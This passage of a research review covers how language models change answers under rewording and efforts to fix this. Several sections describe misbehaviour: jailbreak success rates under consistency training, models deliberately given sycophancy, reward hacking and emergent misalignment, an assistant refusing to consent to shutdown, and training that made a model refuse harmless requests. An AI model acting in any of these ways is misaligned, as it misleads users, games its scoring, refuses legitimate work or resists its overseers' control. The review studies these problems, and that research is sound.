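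This is strong evidence about average scores, but it doesn't show that individual answers stay the same. Hua and colleagues also had people grade the answers to 50 questions from each of six tests, using one model per test. For 73% of the questions, the answers under the 12 templates were all correct or all incorrect. Hua and colleagues present this as high agreement, but for the other 27%, changing the template changed whether the answer was right, even though people did the grading and the models used greedy decoding.

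The share with full agreement was 88% on SimpleQA, 68% on the maths test and 52% on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. Gemma 2 answered the GPQA questions, and many of the changes were probably from one guess to another, as with the negative flips on that test.

Hua and colleagues used different models and templates from Sclar's, so it is unclear how much of the 76-point swing was due to scoring. The scoring objection applies less to Faghih and colleagues. Their models answered in free text, and on the factual tests a grade counted only if at least three of four judge models agreed, including both OpenAI judges. For maths, they treated forms such as 0.25 and 1/4 as the same answer. Faghih and colleagues also found that averages stayed stable while individual answers changed, so the two studies differ mostly in emphasis.

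### Knowledge, or several chances to guess

GPT-4.1 was right on 76.3% of the TruthfulQA questions in their original wording and on 85.7% in at least one wording. Faghih and colleagues treat the second figure as an estimate of what the model knows but cannot reliably retrieve. They argue that a model free to write any answer is very unlikely to be right by chance. A model guessing the capital of France, for instance, would have thousands of cities to choose from.

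A model rarely guesses among all possible answers. Suppose it has narrowed the choice to ten cities, including the correct one, and picks one at random for each wording. With nine wordings, it has a 61% chance of being right at least once, even though it has no information about which of the ten is correct.

The smallest Qwen-3 model knows very little, so its results give some idea of how often a model answers a paraphrase correctly by luck. With reasoning switched on, it attempted more than half of the SimpleQA questions. When it failed on the original wording, it answered at least one paraphrase correctly only 0.9% of the time, compared with 21.6% on TruthfulQA. Lucky answers therefore seem rare on SimpleQA, which asks for specific and obscure facts, and may be fairly common on TruthfulQA. GPT-4.1 recovered 20.4% of its failures on SimpleQA and 44.8% on TruthfulQA. The SimpleQA figure is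 better evidence of hidden knowledge, but it isn't conclusive, because a model that knows more about a subject will also guess better.

A more direct check would be to ask the original question nine times with sampling on. If that produced a right answer as often as nine wordings did, the benefit would come from the extra attempts, not the paraphrases. Faghih and colleagues regard repeated sampling as a separate, complementary kind of test, and their results don't include this comparison.

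The number of questions a model answers correctly in every wording, by contrast, probably understates how many facts it can retrieve reliably, because one faulty paraphrase or grading mistake is enough to make it fail a question.

### Vocabulary, grammar and rankings

In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) examined whether models are more sensitive to changes in vocabulary or grammar. They tested 23 models, with 0.3 to 235 billion weights, on multiple-choice questions (MMLU), questions about Wikipedia passages (SQuAD) and clinical cases (AMEGA). Llama-3.3-70B reworded each test in two ways. In one version it replaced words with synonyms, and in the other it kept the words but rearranged sentences, for example by turning active verbs into passive ones.

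To compare the rankings before and after the change, they used Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

A value of 1 means that the ranking is unchanged, and −1 that it has reversed.

| Test | Average drop with synonyms | Average drop with new grammar | τ with synonyms | τ with new grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (accuracy) | 7.7 points | 1.6 points | 0.98 | 0.99 |
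| SQuAD (overlap with the correct answer) | 3.4 points | 2.7 points | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| AMEGA (score out of 50) | 1.25 points | 0.54 points | 0.89 | 0.87 |

Synonyms did more harm on every test, but the large drop on MMLU probably overstates their effect. One published example is a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, whose theory is known as the hierarchy of needs. The reworded version changed that option to "Ladder of necessities" and "Homeostatic regulation" to "Equilibrium regulation". These are no longer the names of the theories, so a student who knew the subject might hesitate too. Llama had instructions to preserve technical terms but evidently didn't always follow them.

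The scoring explains part of the drop on SQuAD, which supports Hua and colleagues' argument. With synonyms, GPT-4.1 mini lost 4.5 points when its answer had to match the correct one exactly, but only 1.9 points under a measure that gives credit for similar meaning.

Kostić and colleagues conclude that rankings on the more complex tests are brittle. For example, GPT-4.1 nano fell from eighth to twelfth place on SQuAD when the words changed. Even so, the lowest τ in the table, 0.87, means that only about 16 of the 253 possible pairs of the 23 models changed order. The ranking is therefore unreliable for choosing between two models with similar scores, but models with very different scores will usually stay in the same order when the wording changes.

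Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) ran a larger study, *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*. They gave 34 models almost 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six tests, with five paraphrases of each question. Rankings were again stable, with τ above 0.9 on all six tests, but scores mostly fell. On MMLU, 28 models did worse on the paraphrases than on the original questions, five did about the same and one did better. On average, models gave more than one answer to 15% to 30% of the questions, depending on the test.

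Models may score lower on reworded questions because they saw the original questions in training. Lunardi and colleagues found that slightly more models lost accuracy on older tests, which have had longer to spread online, but the trend was not statistically significant. Faghih and colleagues point out that models also answer many paraphrases correctly after failing on the original, which memorising the original would not explain.

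Lunardi and colleagues took each model's most probable first token as its answer, so Hua and colleagues' objection applies to their results. The problem is less serious than in a comparison of templates, because the instructions stayed the same for every paraphrase. But six of the 34 models had almost identical scores on every test, all close to the 25% expected from guessing. These models may have given the same option number to nearly every question, which would make them look almost perfectly consistent.

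This may help explain why the relationship between accuracy and consistency differed with model size. Among models with more than 15 billion weights, the more accurate ones tended to be more consistent, with a correlation of 0.79. Among smaller models, the correlation was −0.51, so the less accurate ones tended to be more consistent.

Kostić and colleagues found that larger models lost more accuracy on MMLU when the words changed, which seems to contradict Faghih and colleagues' results for Qwen-3. But the two lowest-scoring models got only 13.3% and 25.7% of the original questions right, so they had little accuracy to lose. On SQuAD and AMEGA, larger models tended to lose less.

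### Adding text that has nothing to do with the question

Adding irrelevant text before a question can change the answer, even when the question itself stays the same. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put about 10,000 tokens of words made of random letters before questions from four tests. Their experiment includes newer models and deals with chance more carefully than most studies of paraphrases, though it doesn't test rewording.

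For each question, they asked the model 20 times without the extra text and 20 times with it, using ten different passages. If Δᵢ is the change in the share of right answers to question *i*, then

instability = (1/*n*) Σᵢ |Δᵢ|

The absolute value prevents gains and losses from cancelling, but it also makes chance differences look like instability. If a model answers correctly 60% of the time with or without the extra text, its accuracy on two sets of 20 attempts will still differ by about 12 percentage points on average. Zhang and colleagues therefore estimated how much instability chance alone would produce and subtracted it. They made the same correction to a second measure, the average drop in accuracy on the 10% of questions where accuracy dropped most. The table shows results for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, with step-by-step reasoning switched off.

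| Model | Accuracy without extra text | Change in accuracy | Instability | Loss on the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2% | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0% | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0% | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 74.9% | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

GPT-5.5 was the most stable of the models that didn't reason, but its chance of answering correctly still fell by an average of 10 percentage points on its worst questions. Ten tokens of nonsense were enough to cause some instability. The effect also occurred when real web pages or earlier questions and answers replaced the nonsense.

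Questions that became harder for one model after rewording were no more likely than other questions to become harder for another model, so a tester can't deal with this by collecting a list of fragile questions. A model's results tended to change more on questions it had been unsure about, but its uncertainty barely predicted whether those results would get better or worse.

Reasoning reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. When Zhang and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to think step by step, its instability on MMLU-Pro fell from 4.3 to 1.3 points, and its loss on the worst tenth fell from 19.7 to 6.4 points. On SimpleQA, instability fell less, from 3.1 to 1.7 points.

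Post-training appeared to increase instability. On MMLU, Qwen3.5-9B had an instability of 6.3 points after post-training and 3.7 before. For Google's Gemma-4-12B, the loss on the worst tenth was 40.7 points after post-training and 24.5 before. In OLMo 3, whose developers publish copies from each stage of training, both supervised fine-tuning and DPO increased instability. If this holds more generally, post-training that improves a model's answers may also make them depend more on what surrounds the question.

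However, the evidence for this is weaker than for the main results. For these open models, Zhang and colleagues measured the probability of the correct option instead of grading written answers, a method that Hua and colleagues criticise. Post-training may also make a model's probabilities more extreme, in which case the same shift in logits could cause a larger change in probability.

*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar balance of gains and losses when irrelevant statements are part of the problem itself. When such statements were added to logic puzzles, 14.8% of GPT-5 mini's answers went from right to wrong and 14.6% from wrong to right, so its overall accuracy hardly changed.

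### Newer models

The 13 models that Faghih and colleagues tested date from April 2025 or earlier, and some were much weaker than GPT-4.1, so their percentages don't measure how often today's leading models change their answers. The trend with model size and reasoning suggests lower rates for these newer models on questions they can work out, but gives less reason to expect this for obscure facts.

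More recent experiments show that rewording can still greatly affect accuracy in some tasks. In the same set of logic puzzles, changing only the order of the statements altered the GPT models' accuracy by at most 1.4 points. Completely rewriting the statements lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy by a further 9.1 points and that of GPT-5, generally the stronger model, by a further 11.2.

In *AlienBench*, Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen (2026) asked ten models, including GPT-6 Luna and Grok 4.7, to describe creatures from other planets, and counted the features that differed from those of animals on Earth. They found that the scores were sensitive to the prompt's wording, so they averaged each model's results over six prompts. A comparison based on one prompt could mislead readers about which model is more inventive, even though a different description isn't an error in a creative task.

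*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) tested which of two things a model would attend to first, and found evidence of stability. In one prompt, rain begins to fall on an unframed watercolour and on a healthy spaniel in a waterproof coat. Across 262 such prompts, paraphrasing caused no statistically reliable change in how often any of four models put the living subject first. Two judges had checked each paraphrase, and the researchers found no change of meaning in the 50 they inspected themselves. But they compared overall rates, so a model could have changed its choice on many individual prompts if the changes cancelled out.

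## Attempts to make answers consistent across wordings

A developer can deal with inconsistent answers by asking the model each question in several wordings and combining the results, or by training the model further. Combining results leaves the weights unchanged but needs more computation for every answer. Further training changes the weights, so it can have side effects like any other update.

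### Taking a vote

The simplest method is to ask the model several paraphrases of a question and return the most common answer. Suppose a model correctly names Canberra as the capital of Australia in two wordings out of five. If the other three answers are "Sydney", "Melbourne" and "Perth", the vote returns "Canberra". But if all three are "Sydney", the vote returns "Sydney", and a user who would have had a 40% chance of getting the right answer from a randomly chosen wording now has none. Voting also hides the disagreement between wordings, which might have alerted someone who asked twice.

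The same arithmetic applies to a majority vote among repeated samples of a model's answer to one wording. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, if the samples are independent and each is right more than half the time, the vote's accuracy approaches 100% as samples are added. Even if a model is right only 30% of the time, the correct answer can get the most votes when the wrong answers are scattered. Voting among 40 samples raised Google's PaLM's score on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%.

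Voting helps much less when the errors are related, and *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) reports no benefit when they are perfectly correlated. Paraphrases may produce related errors because the same weights process every wording. If the model learned a popular misconception, it will probably repeat it for most wordings.

In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) found that voting among samples lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the hard science questions in GPQA Diamond for Qwen2.5-7B, and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. The overall score could still have risen, because a question with a 20% chance of success can lose at most 20 percentage points, while one with a 60% chance can gain 40. Confidence didn't help identify the bad votes. When a Qwen sample disagreed with the most common answer, its median logit margin for its own answer was still at least 20.4, or odds of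 several hundred million to one.

Faghih and colleagues found that taking the majority answer across paraphrases of a question usually lowered accuracy. Across 13 models and four tests, the majority answer was more accurate than the answer to the original wording in only 8 of 52 comparisons, and less accurate in 39. On TruthfulQA, for example, voting corrected 13.5% of GPT-4.1's wrong answers and made only 5.8% of its right answers wrong. But because the model had more than three times as many right answers as wrong ones, it gained about 13 correct answers and lost about 18.

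Faulty paraphrases explain part of this. When Faghih and colleagues kept only the GSM8K paraphrases that GPT-5 also approved, voting raised accuracy for seven of the 13 models, though only two of them gained more than two points.

### Letting the model rephrase the question

*Improving Consistency in Large Language Models through Chain of Guidance* (2025) has the model paraphrase the question, draft an answer to each paraphrase, and then pick the best answer instead of taking a vote. A correct answer that appeared only once can therefore still be chosen, but only if the model can identify it as the best.

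Faghih and colleagues tried self-paraphrasing, a version that takes less compute. They use a single prompt to ask the model to write several paraphrases, use them to understand the question better, and give one final answer. They tested it on a subset of SimpleQA and report that it improved six of seven models. The table shows the percentages before and after. The last column, calculated from the others, is the share of attempted questions that the model got right.

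| Model | Right | Wrong | Not attempted | Right when attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 9.2 → 12.3 | 39.5 → 68.2 | 51.3 → 19.4 | 19 → 15 |
| GPT-4.1 | 39.4 → 41.8 | 50.0 → 50.2 | 10.6 → 8.0 | 44 → 45 |
| GPT-4o | 20.9 → 18.4 | 25.5 → 18.9 | 53.6 → 62.7 | 45 → 49 |
| Llama-3-8B | 4.0 → 5.8 | 39.2 → 54.0 | 56.7 → 40.2 | 9 → 10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.0 → 2.0 | 3.7 → 10.8 | 95.3 → 87.2 | 21 → 16 |
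| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.5 → 1.1 | 2.4 → 21.8 | 97.2 → 77.1 | 17 → 5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.7 → 4.0 | 48.3 → 76.3 | 49.0 → 19.7 | 5 → 5 |

Most of these improvements seem to come from extra guessing. Qwen3-8B's right answers rose by 1.3 points and its wrong answers by 28, so its additional attempts succeeded about as rarely as its earlier ones. GPT-4.1 is the exception, with 2.4 points more right answers and almost no more wrong ones. GPT-4o declined to answer more often and gave fewer right answers, but a larger share of its answers were right.

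The experiment also measured accuracy, not consistency. It doesn't show whether people who word the question differently would now get the same answer.

### Training on paraphrases

A developer can add a term to the training loss that penalises different answers to two wordings of a question. But a model that gave the same answer to every question would also avoid this penalty. Training therefore also needs a target answer, which can be the correct answer or the model's own answer to one chosen wording.

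Choi (2025), in *RoParQ*, used correct answers to multiple-choice questions to fine-tune models to restate the question, write a paraphrase, check that the paraphrase leads to the same option, and only then answer. Choi took questions from four existing tests and had Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each reword them. To find difficult cases, Choi gave the original and both rewordings to Llama-3.1-8B with the options in eight different orders. A question stayed in the collection if Llama answered correctly in all eight orders for only one or two of the three wordings.

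Choi's consistency score is based on the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across the three wordings, averaged over the questions:

score = −log₂(average standard deviation)

The table converts the scores back into standard deviations, in percentage points, so lower numbers mean more consistent answers.

| Model | Questions | Accuracy | Spread across wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Knowledge | 78.1% → 79.8% | 22.0 → 16.2 |
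| | Maths | 73.8% → 68.5% | 26.4 → 20.1 |
| Mistral-7B | Knowledge | 69.7% → 73.5% | 15.8 → 13.8 |
| | Maths | 34.4% → 40.5% | 15.1 → 16.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | Knowledge | 80.2% → 82.1% | 13.9 → 13.2 |
| | Maths | 94.2% → 95.1% | 4.5 → 3.5 |

Consistency and accuracy can move in opposite directions. In maths, Llama became more consistent but less accurate, while Mistral became more accurate but slightly less consistent.

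The choice of questions also inflates Llama's large gains in consistency. Choi selected questions that Llama had answered inconsistently, so almost any change to Llama would have made it look more consistent on them. The other two models, which weren't used to select the questions, improved much less. All these results come from held-out RoParQ questions, so they can't show whether the models got worse at other tasks.

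Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on paraphrases of factual questions from the SimpleQuestions dataset, with the correct answers as targets. The paraphrases came from their *Hallucination-R1* generator, which they had trained to provoke mistakes. They then tested the fine-tuned model on up to eight new paraphrases per question, written by four generators. These are the results with DeepSeek-V3's paraphrases, in percent. PopQA is a set of factual questions that they didn't use in training.

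| Test | Average accuracy | Right in all wordings | Right in at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQuestions | 21.6 → 26.3 | 5.7 → 18.3 | 42.0 → 36.0 |
| PopQA | 15.9 → 17.9 | 6.1 → 10.6 | 26.5 → 24.5 |

The improvement doesn't depend on the generator's style, since it also appeared with paraphrases from the other three models. But the share of questions the model answered correctly in at least one wording fell in all eight comparisons. On SimpleQuestions, at least 6% of the questions went from sometimes right to never right. Some of those earlier right answers were probably lucky guesses. Where they weren't, training made the wrong answer consistent, as happened with the three votes for "Sydney".

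Yu and colleagues call this experiment preliminary. They compared the trained model only with the original one, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the paraphrases. Fine-tuning on correct answers to the original wordings alone might have taught the model some of the same facts and the usual form of the answers. They also tested the model only on factual questions, so any side effects on other abilities are unknown.

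Another training method doesn't require written paraphrases. In *Same Question, Different Words*, Fu and Barez train a change to the model's internal vectors that acts like a particularly difficult rewording. They present the method as an alternative to those that need a lot of computation for every answer.

### Training a model to match its own answers

Consistency training takes its training target from the model itself. Irpan, Turner and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested two forms of it in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025). They paired each "clean" prompt with a "wrapped" version containing something the model should ignore, either a user's preference for a wrong answer or a jailbreak (text designed to make a model comply with a harmful request).

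The first form, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), is supervised fine-tuning. The model answers the clean prompt, and training makes it more likely to give the same response to the wrapped one. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) gives the loss as

loss = −Σ log *p*(*y* | *x*)

where *y* is the model's original response to the clean prompt and the sum runs over the other versions *x* of that prompt. The second form, activation consistency training (ACT), doesn't use responses. It penalises the squared distance between the model's internal vectors on the wrapped prompt and its original vectors on the clean one, at the tokens the two prompts share at the end.

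Both forms made Gemma and Gemini models less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer. Irpan and colleagues also found that BCT didn't lower accuracy on ordinary MMLU questions. Fine-tuning on old responses from GPT-3.5 generally did worse than BCT on both measures. This fits the earlier evidence that models forget less when they learn from their own current responses.

BCT protected against jailbreaks much better than ACT, but it also made the model refuse more harmless requests that looked harmful. On one set of harmful requests, BCT cut the success rate of attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9%. Averaged over two tests of each kind, attacks succeeded 5.7% of the time after BCT and 38.1% after ACT, while the model answered 75.5% of the harmless requests after BCT and 88.3% after ACT. The tests included only 191 harmless prompts, so the size of the second difference is uncertain. Irpan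 and colleagues expect that adding examples of harmless requests to the training data would reduce the problem, but they didn't test this.

They also warned that models might learn to ignore too much, and that training could make a model consistently unsafe if its clean responses were unsafe. They avoided the second problem by keeping only prompts that the model had originally responded to safely. Later experiments have measured versions of both problems.

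### Ignoring hints that are right

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, trained two small models with four methods, including BCT and ACT. The prompts contained hints such as "I believe the answer is B". On questions the models couldn't answer correctly without a hint, they followed both right and wrong hints more than half the time before training and far less often afterwards. The drop for right hints ranged from 2 points smaller to 7 points larger than the drop for wrong hints.

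Whether ignoring hints harms a model depends on how often the hints are right. About 80% of the hints in the training data were wrong, so ignoring them was sensible there. If a model's users are usually right, ignoring their hints will make it less accurate on questions it can't answer alone. Gupta and colleagues tried to make BCT more selective by choosing targets based on whether the hint was right, but this mostly weakened the whole effect.

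The training also generalised poorly to hints in other positions. All the training hints came before the question. Among hints that the original Llama-3.1-8B followed at similar rates, ACT removed 82% of the influence of wrong hints placed before the answer options, but only 17% for those placed after them. Testing only with hints in the same position as in training would not reveal this difference.

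A later update can also reduce the improvement from training. After 125 steps of fine-tuning on ordinary instructions, the Gemma models lost between 19% and 45% of their improvement, depending on the method. The same fine-tuning made the original model more likely to follow hints, by enough to explain the loss.

### Making bad behavior consistent

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested what happens when the model's own responses are a bad target. They deliberately gave 108 models faults such as sycophancy, emergent misalignment or reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), then applied seven consistency methods. The table shows the average change, in percentage points, in the rate of bad behavior for the two methods that Irpan and colleagues used.

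| Fault | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −48.5 | −55.2 |
| Emergent misalignment | −17.5 | −17.2 |
| Sycophancy | +10.0 | +18.8 |

Different starting points may explain why sycophancy increased here but not in Irpan and colleagues' work. Irpan and colleagues' models usually gave sound responses to clean prompts, so matching those responses helped. Africa and Mani's sycophantic models often flattered the user even on clean prompts, and training spread that behavior. The increase for BCT is less certain, because sycophancy fell in about a third of the runs. Across Africa and Mani's methods, sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in Llama models without instruction training and hardly changed in those with it, so the danger may be smaller for ordinary chatbots.

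Africa and Mani also found that the models became more compliant with harmful requests, a side effect unrelated to the faults they had planted. The average score on StrongREJECT, which measures this compliance, rose from 0.003 to 0.113, and the score rose in 489 of 494 runs. It is unclear whether the consistency methods caused this or whether any further fine-tuning would have done the same.

### Differences in wording that matter

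None of these experiments measured whether training on paraphrases makes a model overlook small changes in wording that alter the meaning. There is good reason to suspect that it does, though this remains a conjecture. "Is a whale heavier than a horse?" and "Is a whale lighter than a horse?" share nearly all their words, so training on each probably changes the weights in ways that overlap about as much as they would for two true paraphrases. Training a model to answer paraphrases alike could therefore also make it answer these two questions alike, much as training models to refuse harmful requests also made them refuse harmless ones that looked similar.

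The questions Choi and Yu and colleagues used can't reveal this, because every wording of a question has the same right answer. A model that had stopped distinguishing "heavier" from "lighter", or "pavement" from "sidewalk", could still do well on them. To find the problem, a developer would have to test the model before and after the training on pairs of similar questions with different right answers.

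## Tracing an error to its cause and checking that a fix worked

Programmers usually debug a program by reproducing the error, finding its cause, fixing it and testing the program again. Developers of language models follow much the same steps, but the side effects of training and the model's sensitivity to wording make each step harder.

| Step | Difficulty from side effects | Difficulty from wording |
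|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the error | An update may have changed the answer since a user reported it | The model may answer correctly when a tester words the question slightly differently |
| Locate the cause | The cause may be training on another subject | The error may depend on a detail of the wording that nobody suspects |
| Repair it | The repair may break other answers | The repair may work only for wordings like those in the training |
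| Test again | Any other answer may have changed | Every test question has many possible wordings |

### Reproducing the error

Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, report that Claude Haiku 4.5, when asked "Is 5+8=13?", replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. They built a program called SURF to search for errors of a chosen kind, such as contradicting a user who is right. SURF writes prompts that combine several features, such as being in Russian or asking about cars, and a judge model scores the replies. In the next round, SURF is more likely to use features from the prompts that got the worst replies.

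Murray and colleagues then took the 45 worst prompts from each of nine searches, wrote 20 variations of each and ran every variation 100 times. In most searches, tens of percent of the replies still showed the error, only slightly fewer than with the original prompts. These errors were easy to reproduce, but SURF is more likely to keep prompts that fail often. An error that one user saw once may depend on chance or on one exact wording. If developers can't reproduce it, they can't tell whether a fix has worked.

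### How OpenAI traced the creature metaphors

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company investigated a verbal habit in its models and found a likely cause. Users complained that GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, was overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked its replies for verbal habits. A safety researcher had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times and asked colleagues to include them in the check. After the release, ChatGPT used "goblin" 175% more often than before and "gremlin" 52% more often. The increase didn't seem alarming at the time, but the habit became much more noticeable with GPT-5.4.

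A second investigation found that the metaphors were concentrated among users who had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, an optional setting with a system prompt that called for playful language. This personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. The word was therefore about 78 times as frequent in its responses as in all the others.

The system prompt explained part of this, but not why the habit grew from one release to the next. OpenAI compared responses generated during reinforcement learning that contained the creature words with responses to the same tasks that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets examined, the score meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to be higher for responses with the words.

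OpenAI had used that score only with the Nerdy prompt, but the metaphors increased by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it. The same weights produce responses with and without the prompt, so it is unsurprising that the habit spread. Developers also reuse a model's responses as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which can strengthen a habit further. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with suspiciously many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

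In March 2026, OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality. It also removed the score that favoured creature words and filtered such words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never offered the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction against the metaphors to the text that precedes each conversation in Codex, its programming assistant.

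The evidence for this cause is good but circumstantial. The concentration of the metaphors, the scores and the parallel rise during training all support it. A direct test would compare a model trained with the score to one trained without it, but OpenAI describes no such comparison. It also reports no results from a model trained entirely after the repair, so the last step of debugging, checking that the fix worked, was still incomplete in April 2026.

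This error was unusually easy to trace. A computer can count "goblin" in a huge number of replies without judging their quality, and most of the mentions came from one setting that developers could switch on and off. Counting still had limits, because most uses of "frog" turned out to be legitimate.

A wrong fact is harder to count. If a model sometimes names Sydney as the capital of Australia, a search for "Sydney" will mostly find correct replies. Bad judgement may involve no distinctive words, so a tester has to assess each reply in context. Advice to lie down in a dark room, for example, is reasonable for someone with a migraine but dangerous for someone with a bleed around the brain. A combination of changes may also cause an error, as OpenAI suspected when GPT-4o became too flattering.

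### Estimating the influence of a training example

When an error has no obvious source, researchers can try to identify the training examples that produced it, which is called training data attribution. Influence functions, a method from statistics, estimate how an answer's probability would change if a particular text were added to the training data.

The method assumes that training has reached weights where the loss is as low as it can get nearby. Adding an example *m* tilts the loss slightly, so its lowest point moves. How far it moves depends on how sharply the loss curves, which the Hessian, *H*, records in a table of second derivatives. If ε is the small weight given to the new example in the loss, then

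change in the model's weights ≈ ε × *H*⁻¹ ∇log *p*(*m*)

where ∇ stands for the gradient. Multiplying this change by the gradient of an answer's log-probability, and leaving out ε, gives the example's influence on answer *a*:

influence of *m* on *a* = ∇log *p*(*a*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇log *p*(*m*)

Without *H*⁻¹, this would be the overlap between two gradients, as in Ren and Sutherland's formula. *H*⁻¹ reduces an example's influence in directions where the loss curves steeply, because moving the weights in those directions would sharply raise the loss on the rest of the training data. Suppose a model has two weights, with curvatures of 4 and 1, and an answer depends equally on both. An example that pushes only on the first weight has an influence of 1/4, while an equally strong push on the second has an influence of 1. The gradient overlap would be the same for both examples.

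For a model with 52 billion weights, *H* has about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, far too many to store. Older methods avoid storing *H* by solving the equation step by step, but they may need thousands of steps, each of which takes about as much computation as a gradient. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used an approximation called EK-FAC, which builds *H* from much smaller tables for each layer. It was about as accurate as the usual method and orders of magnitude faster, so they could apply it to models of that size.

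Calculating a gradient for every training text that might be responsible also takes a lot of computing power. Grosse and colleagues reduced the work by selecting texts that shared important words with the question and by studying dozens of questions at once. They could still search only part of the pre-training data, so they probably missed some of the most influential texts.

In one example from Grosse and colleagues, an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million weights, the most influential training texts shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the reply but had little to do with its meaning. For a model with 52 billion weights, the most influential text was a science-fiction scene in which the computer Hal pleads with a spaceship's crew to stay. Grosse and colleagues also found that a text's influence fell to almost zero when its key phrases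 appeared in the opposite order, which agrees with the experiments on facts learned in one direction.

The influence on a typical reply was spread over many training texts. If this also holds for a factual error, deleting the few most influential texts probably won't correct it.

The formula also describes only a tiny change near the final weights. Earlier research found that influence functions are poor at predicting the result of actual retraining, so Grosse and colleagues checked their estimates against a different quantity that stays closer to the trained weights. They didn't test how well that quantity predicts retraining. An influential text is therefore only a possible cause of the error and needs further investigation.

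Their calculations covered only the feed-forward networks of pre-trained models, although many errors come from post-training. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) extends the method to fine-tuned models. In a separate test on a very small model with a single stage of training, the estimates had an accuracy score of 0.612 when they included the attention weights and 0.523 with only the feed-forward networks.

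### Searching the data for patterns

A simpler approach is to look for patterns in the training data that resemble the error. Murray and colleagues built a second program, TURF, to do this for the fine-tuning data of Tülu 3, an open model from the research institute Ai2. First, a language model writes ten short phrases describing each training prompt and ten describing each response, such as "uses formal vocabulary" or "provides code examples". When Tülu 3 makes an error, TURF picks the phrase that best describes what is wrong with the reply and retrieves the 1,000 most similar descriptions of training responses. It then counts how often each feature of the prompt that led to the error appears in the prompts paired with those responses, to find the most common ones.

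| Error | Pattern in the fine-tuning data |
|---|---|
| Writing code in reply to an ordinary request in formal language | "Elucidate" appears about 2,000 times, 85% of them in one programming dataset |
| Claiming that Ai2 made other organisations' models | 220 of about 940,000 prompts teach Tülu 3 who made it |
| Denying that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod | About 250 examples reject false claims in the same form, such as a question about when James Watt invented the airplane |

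These patterns are only correlations, so Murray and colleagues tested the last one by training models with different numbers of the 250 examples. The models rejected fewer true facts when the training data had fewer of these examples, or when it also included correctly answered questions about real inventions. They still rejected more than 90% of false claims in every case, so the fix did not damage the behavior the examples were meant to teach. Leaving out the larger dataset that the examples came from also made the models less inclined to contradict people, which suggests that its other examples had contributed to this tendency.

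Patterns in the training data can also explain why wording matters. In one maths dataset, 23% of the prompts contained LaTeX, a code for typesetting formulas, compared with 0.07% in the other maths datasets. Most of its responses used the mathematical software sympy. When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to other maths questions without changing their meaning, Tülu 3 used sympy 50% more often. Its accuracy fell because it had no access to the software and made up the results.

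They also reformatted 1,500 logic questions to match the layout of a data-extraction task from Tülu 3's training. Tülu 3's answers became 70% shorter on average and its accuracy fell by 14%, while a Qwen2 model's results barely changed. Developers who find such a pattern may be able to make a model less sensitive to wording by changing the training data, without training it on paraphrases.

TURF searches only supervised fine-tuning data, and reinforcement learning can strengthen or weaken what a model learned from that data. For example, a search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data would have found the mentions of goblins, but not the reinforcement learning scores that had made earlier models produce them.

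In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) examine preference data before training begins. They use a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal vectors into features that people can often interpret. If a feature is more common in the preferred responses than in the rejected ones, they predict that training will strengthen it. For features of the whole dataset, these predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in how much Llama-3.1-8B changed, compared with 58% for features tied to particular kinds of prompt.

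The analysis also showed that the widely used Dolci dataset often rewards complying with unsafe requests, and the model did become less safe after training on it. But Bhalla and colleagues compared predicted and actual changes on prompts from the same dataset, so the percentages don't show how well the method predicts side effects on other subjects.

They also planted faults on purpose, including a habit of bringing up goblins, by altering 5% of the training data. They then compared four ways of preventing a model from learning such a fault:

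- **Token filtering** leaves the words that express the fault out of training.
- **Reward shaping** subtracts points for the fault from a response's score.
- **Inoculation prompting** adds an instruction that asks for the fault during training, so that the model has less need to learn it as a general habit.
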